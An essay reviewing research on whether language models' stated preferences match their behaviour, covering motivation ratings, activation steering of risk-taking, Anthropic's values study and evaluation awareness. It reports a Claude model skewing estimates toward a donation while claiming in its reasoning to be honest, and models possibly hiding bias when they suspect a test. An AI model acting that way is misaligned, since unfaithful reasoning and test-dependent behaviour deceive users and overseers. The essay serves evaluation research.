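Preferences between tasks may differ from preferences between outcomes in how well they predict behavior. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five older models how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks. When a model later chose between two tasks, expecting to do the one it picked, it tended to choose the one it had rated higher. A judge model also tended to give better marks to work on tasks with higher ratings (the average correlation was 0.33).

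That correlation doesn't separate how much a model likes a task from how difficult the task is. One task was to count from 1 to 1 billion, which a model can reasonably call unappealing and cannot complete. In a reply below the post, Ackerman argues that a model's rating of a task may be a prediction of how well it will do. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the reward.

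Nahum and colleagues also changed the models' motivation by adding a sentence to the prompt. Promising a $1,000 reward raised the models' reported motivation and made them more likely to choose the task, but its effect on the quality of their work varied by model. Calling the task pointless reliably made the work worse. However, one version of that prompt told the model there was no point in trying hard, which is close to an instruction not to try.

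Games let researchers compare measured preferences with a sequence of decisions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a model's preferences from questions asked outside a game, then uses them to predict the outcome of the game's final round, when the model has no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would earn for itself.

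### Saying "I take risks" and taking them

All of these studies compare models' answers with their behaviour without intervening inside the models. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) intervened inside four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used *activation steering*, which adds a fixed set of numbers, called a direction, to a model's internal activations while it produces an answer. Researchers can add the same direction when the model fills in a questionnaire and when it plays a game, so the intervention stays the same even if the prompts differ.

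The models answered two questionnaires designed for people, one about general personality and one about willingness to take specific risks. They also played two games, one that involves turning over cards and one that involves pumping up a balloon. In both, a player can keep going for a larger reward but may lose it. The researchers built directions from three kinds of material and compared their effects with those of random directions. They counted an effect only if it was the intended one and was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of the random directions.

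| What the direction came from | Clear effect on behaviour in the games | Clear effect on the questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of personality, including of risk-takers | 0 of 40 tests | 31 of 40 tests |
| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 tests | Weak and inconsistent |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a game | 11 of 16 tests | 24 of 32 tests |

Directions built from descriptions of a thrill-seeker made the models describe themselves as bolder but did not make them play more boldly. Directions built from the models' own choices made them play more boldly without making them describe themselves as bolder. Instructions seemed to affect both self-description and play, but about two thirds of their effect on play disappeared when the researchers removed surface cues, such as a tendency to pick larger numbers.

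The behavioural result may reflect something like "turn over more cards" rather than an attitude to risk, because a direction built from choices in one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other. That would help explain why the direction did not change the questionnaire answers. The finding about self-reports is therefore more secure than any claim that the researchers located a model's real appetite for risk.

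Kocielnik and colleagues could also make a model report more risk-taking while taking less risk, or the reverse, by combining two directions with opposite signs. This worked for 69% to 89% of the combinations. Evaluating a model that has learned to call itself cautious, as in Dhoot and colleagues' character training, therefore requires testing its choices as well as giving it a questionnaire.

In an earlier paper, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) found that models' self-reports of what they intended to do in a specific task agreed with their behaviour only within the same session, and only for behaviour under their deliberate control. Even that agreement may arise because the model sees its earlier answer and stays consistent with it.

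### Values in real conversations

Researchers can also infer values from behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) sampled 309,815 conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task, split equally across three Claude models and 20 languages. A Claude model marked each of 339 values, such as warmth or accuracy, as present or absent in Claude's replies.

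Anthropic reduced these labels to four scales: deference to caution, warmth to rigour, depth to brevity, and candour to execution. Together they capture 15% of the variation between conversations that remains after adjusting for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards warmth and deference, and Opus 4.7 towards rigour and caution. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian.

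The differences between models are small. On the scale from deference to caution, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 are 0.38 standard deviations apart. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen Opus conversation would be more cautious than a randomly chosen Sonnet one only about 61% of the time.

Differences that small could partly come from the judge. The judge was Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models in the study, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. Sonnet would distort the comparison between models if it rated its own style as warmer than it is. Anthropic says the results match how its staff and users describe the models, which is somewhat reassuring, but those descriptions did not come from a blind test.

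Comparisons between languages have a similar problem, because a judge may mistake ordinary politeness in Hindi for warmth. Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but could not rule out some remaining bias. In *Values in the Wild* (2025), the earlier study that supplied the list of values, human reviewers found that the labels fitted the conversations 98.8% of the time, though approving a label is easier than independently choosing the same one.

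The study describes what Claude expresses but does not test whether Claude's stated preferences predict it. Anthropic could test this by asking each of the three models whether it would rather be warm or rigorous, then comparing the answers with the models' positions on the scale. Because there are only three models, comparing many values within each model would be better.

### When a model suspects a test

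Another advantage of real conversations is that the user is not pretending. Nearly all the other experiments invent a situation, and a model may notice. A commenter on Ackerman's post suggested that models can probably tell the competition is fake. This would explain why the rewards had no effect, since a model has no reason to work harder for a reward, such as saving pandas, that it believes is fake.

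Ackerman replied that the harmful causes were in the same prompts and did change the models' work. When the models reasoned before writing, two other models read that reasoning and judged that it rarely expressed suspicion and much more often treated the story as real.

Neither reply settles the matter. Training against harmful requests may make a model write worse for a bioweapons programme even if it thinks the programme is fictional. A model's reasoning may also leave out what influences the model. In another experiment by Betley and colleagues, a user asked for an estimate, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned that a figure above or below a threshold would trigger a donation to a good cause. About 90% of Claude Opus 4.8's estimates fell on the side that helped the good cause, compared with an expected 50% if it had ignored the donation. Yet in its reasoning,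 the model typically claimed that its estimate was honest.

In the giraffe experiment, the bias fell on average when the researchers added a note that the prompt was an evaluation. Models that suspect a test may therefore hide the influence of their preferences, and laboratory results would then understate it. But the system prompt from Claude's public website also often greatly reduced the bias, so experiments without that prompt may overstate the bias ordinary users encounter. Betley and colleagues add that recent system cards for Claude report high honesty overall, with exceptions involving awareness of being evaluated.

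Another objection to self-reports is that a model may simply repeat the answers that training rewarded. This applies to Claude Mythos 5's endorsement of its constitution. Anthropic replies that trained preferences can still be authentic, but this assumes that training produced a preference and not just a way of talking about one. The steering experiment shows that a model can have one without the other, at least for risk-taking in small models.

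Suspicion is easier to test, because researchers could repeat the incentive experiment with a sentence saying that the sponsor is fictional, and again with one of the same length saying that the sponsor is real. If disbelief was hiding an effect, preferred outcomes should win more often in the second version. The researchers should then actually pay for the outcomes, which they could afford if they replaced the thousand lives with donations of a few dollars.
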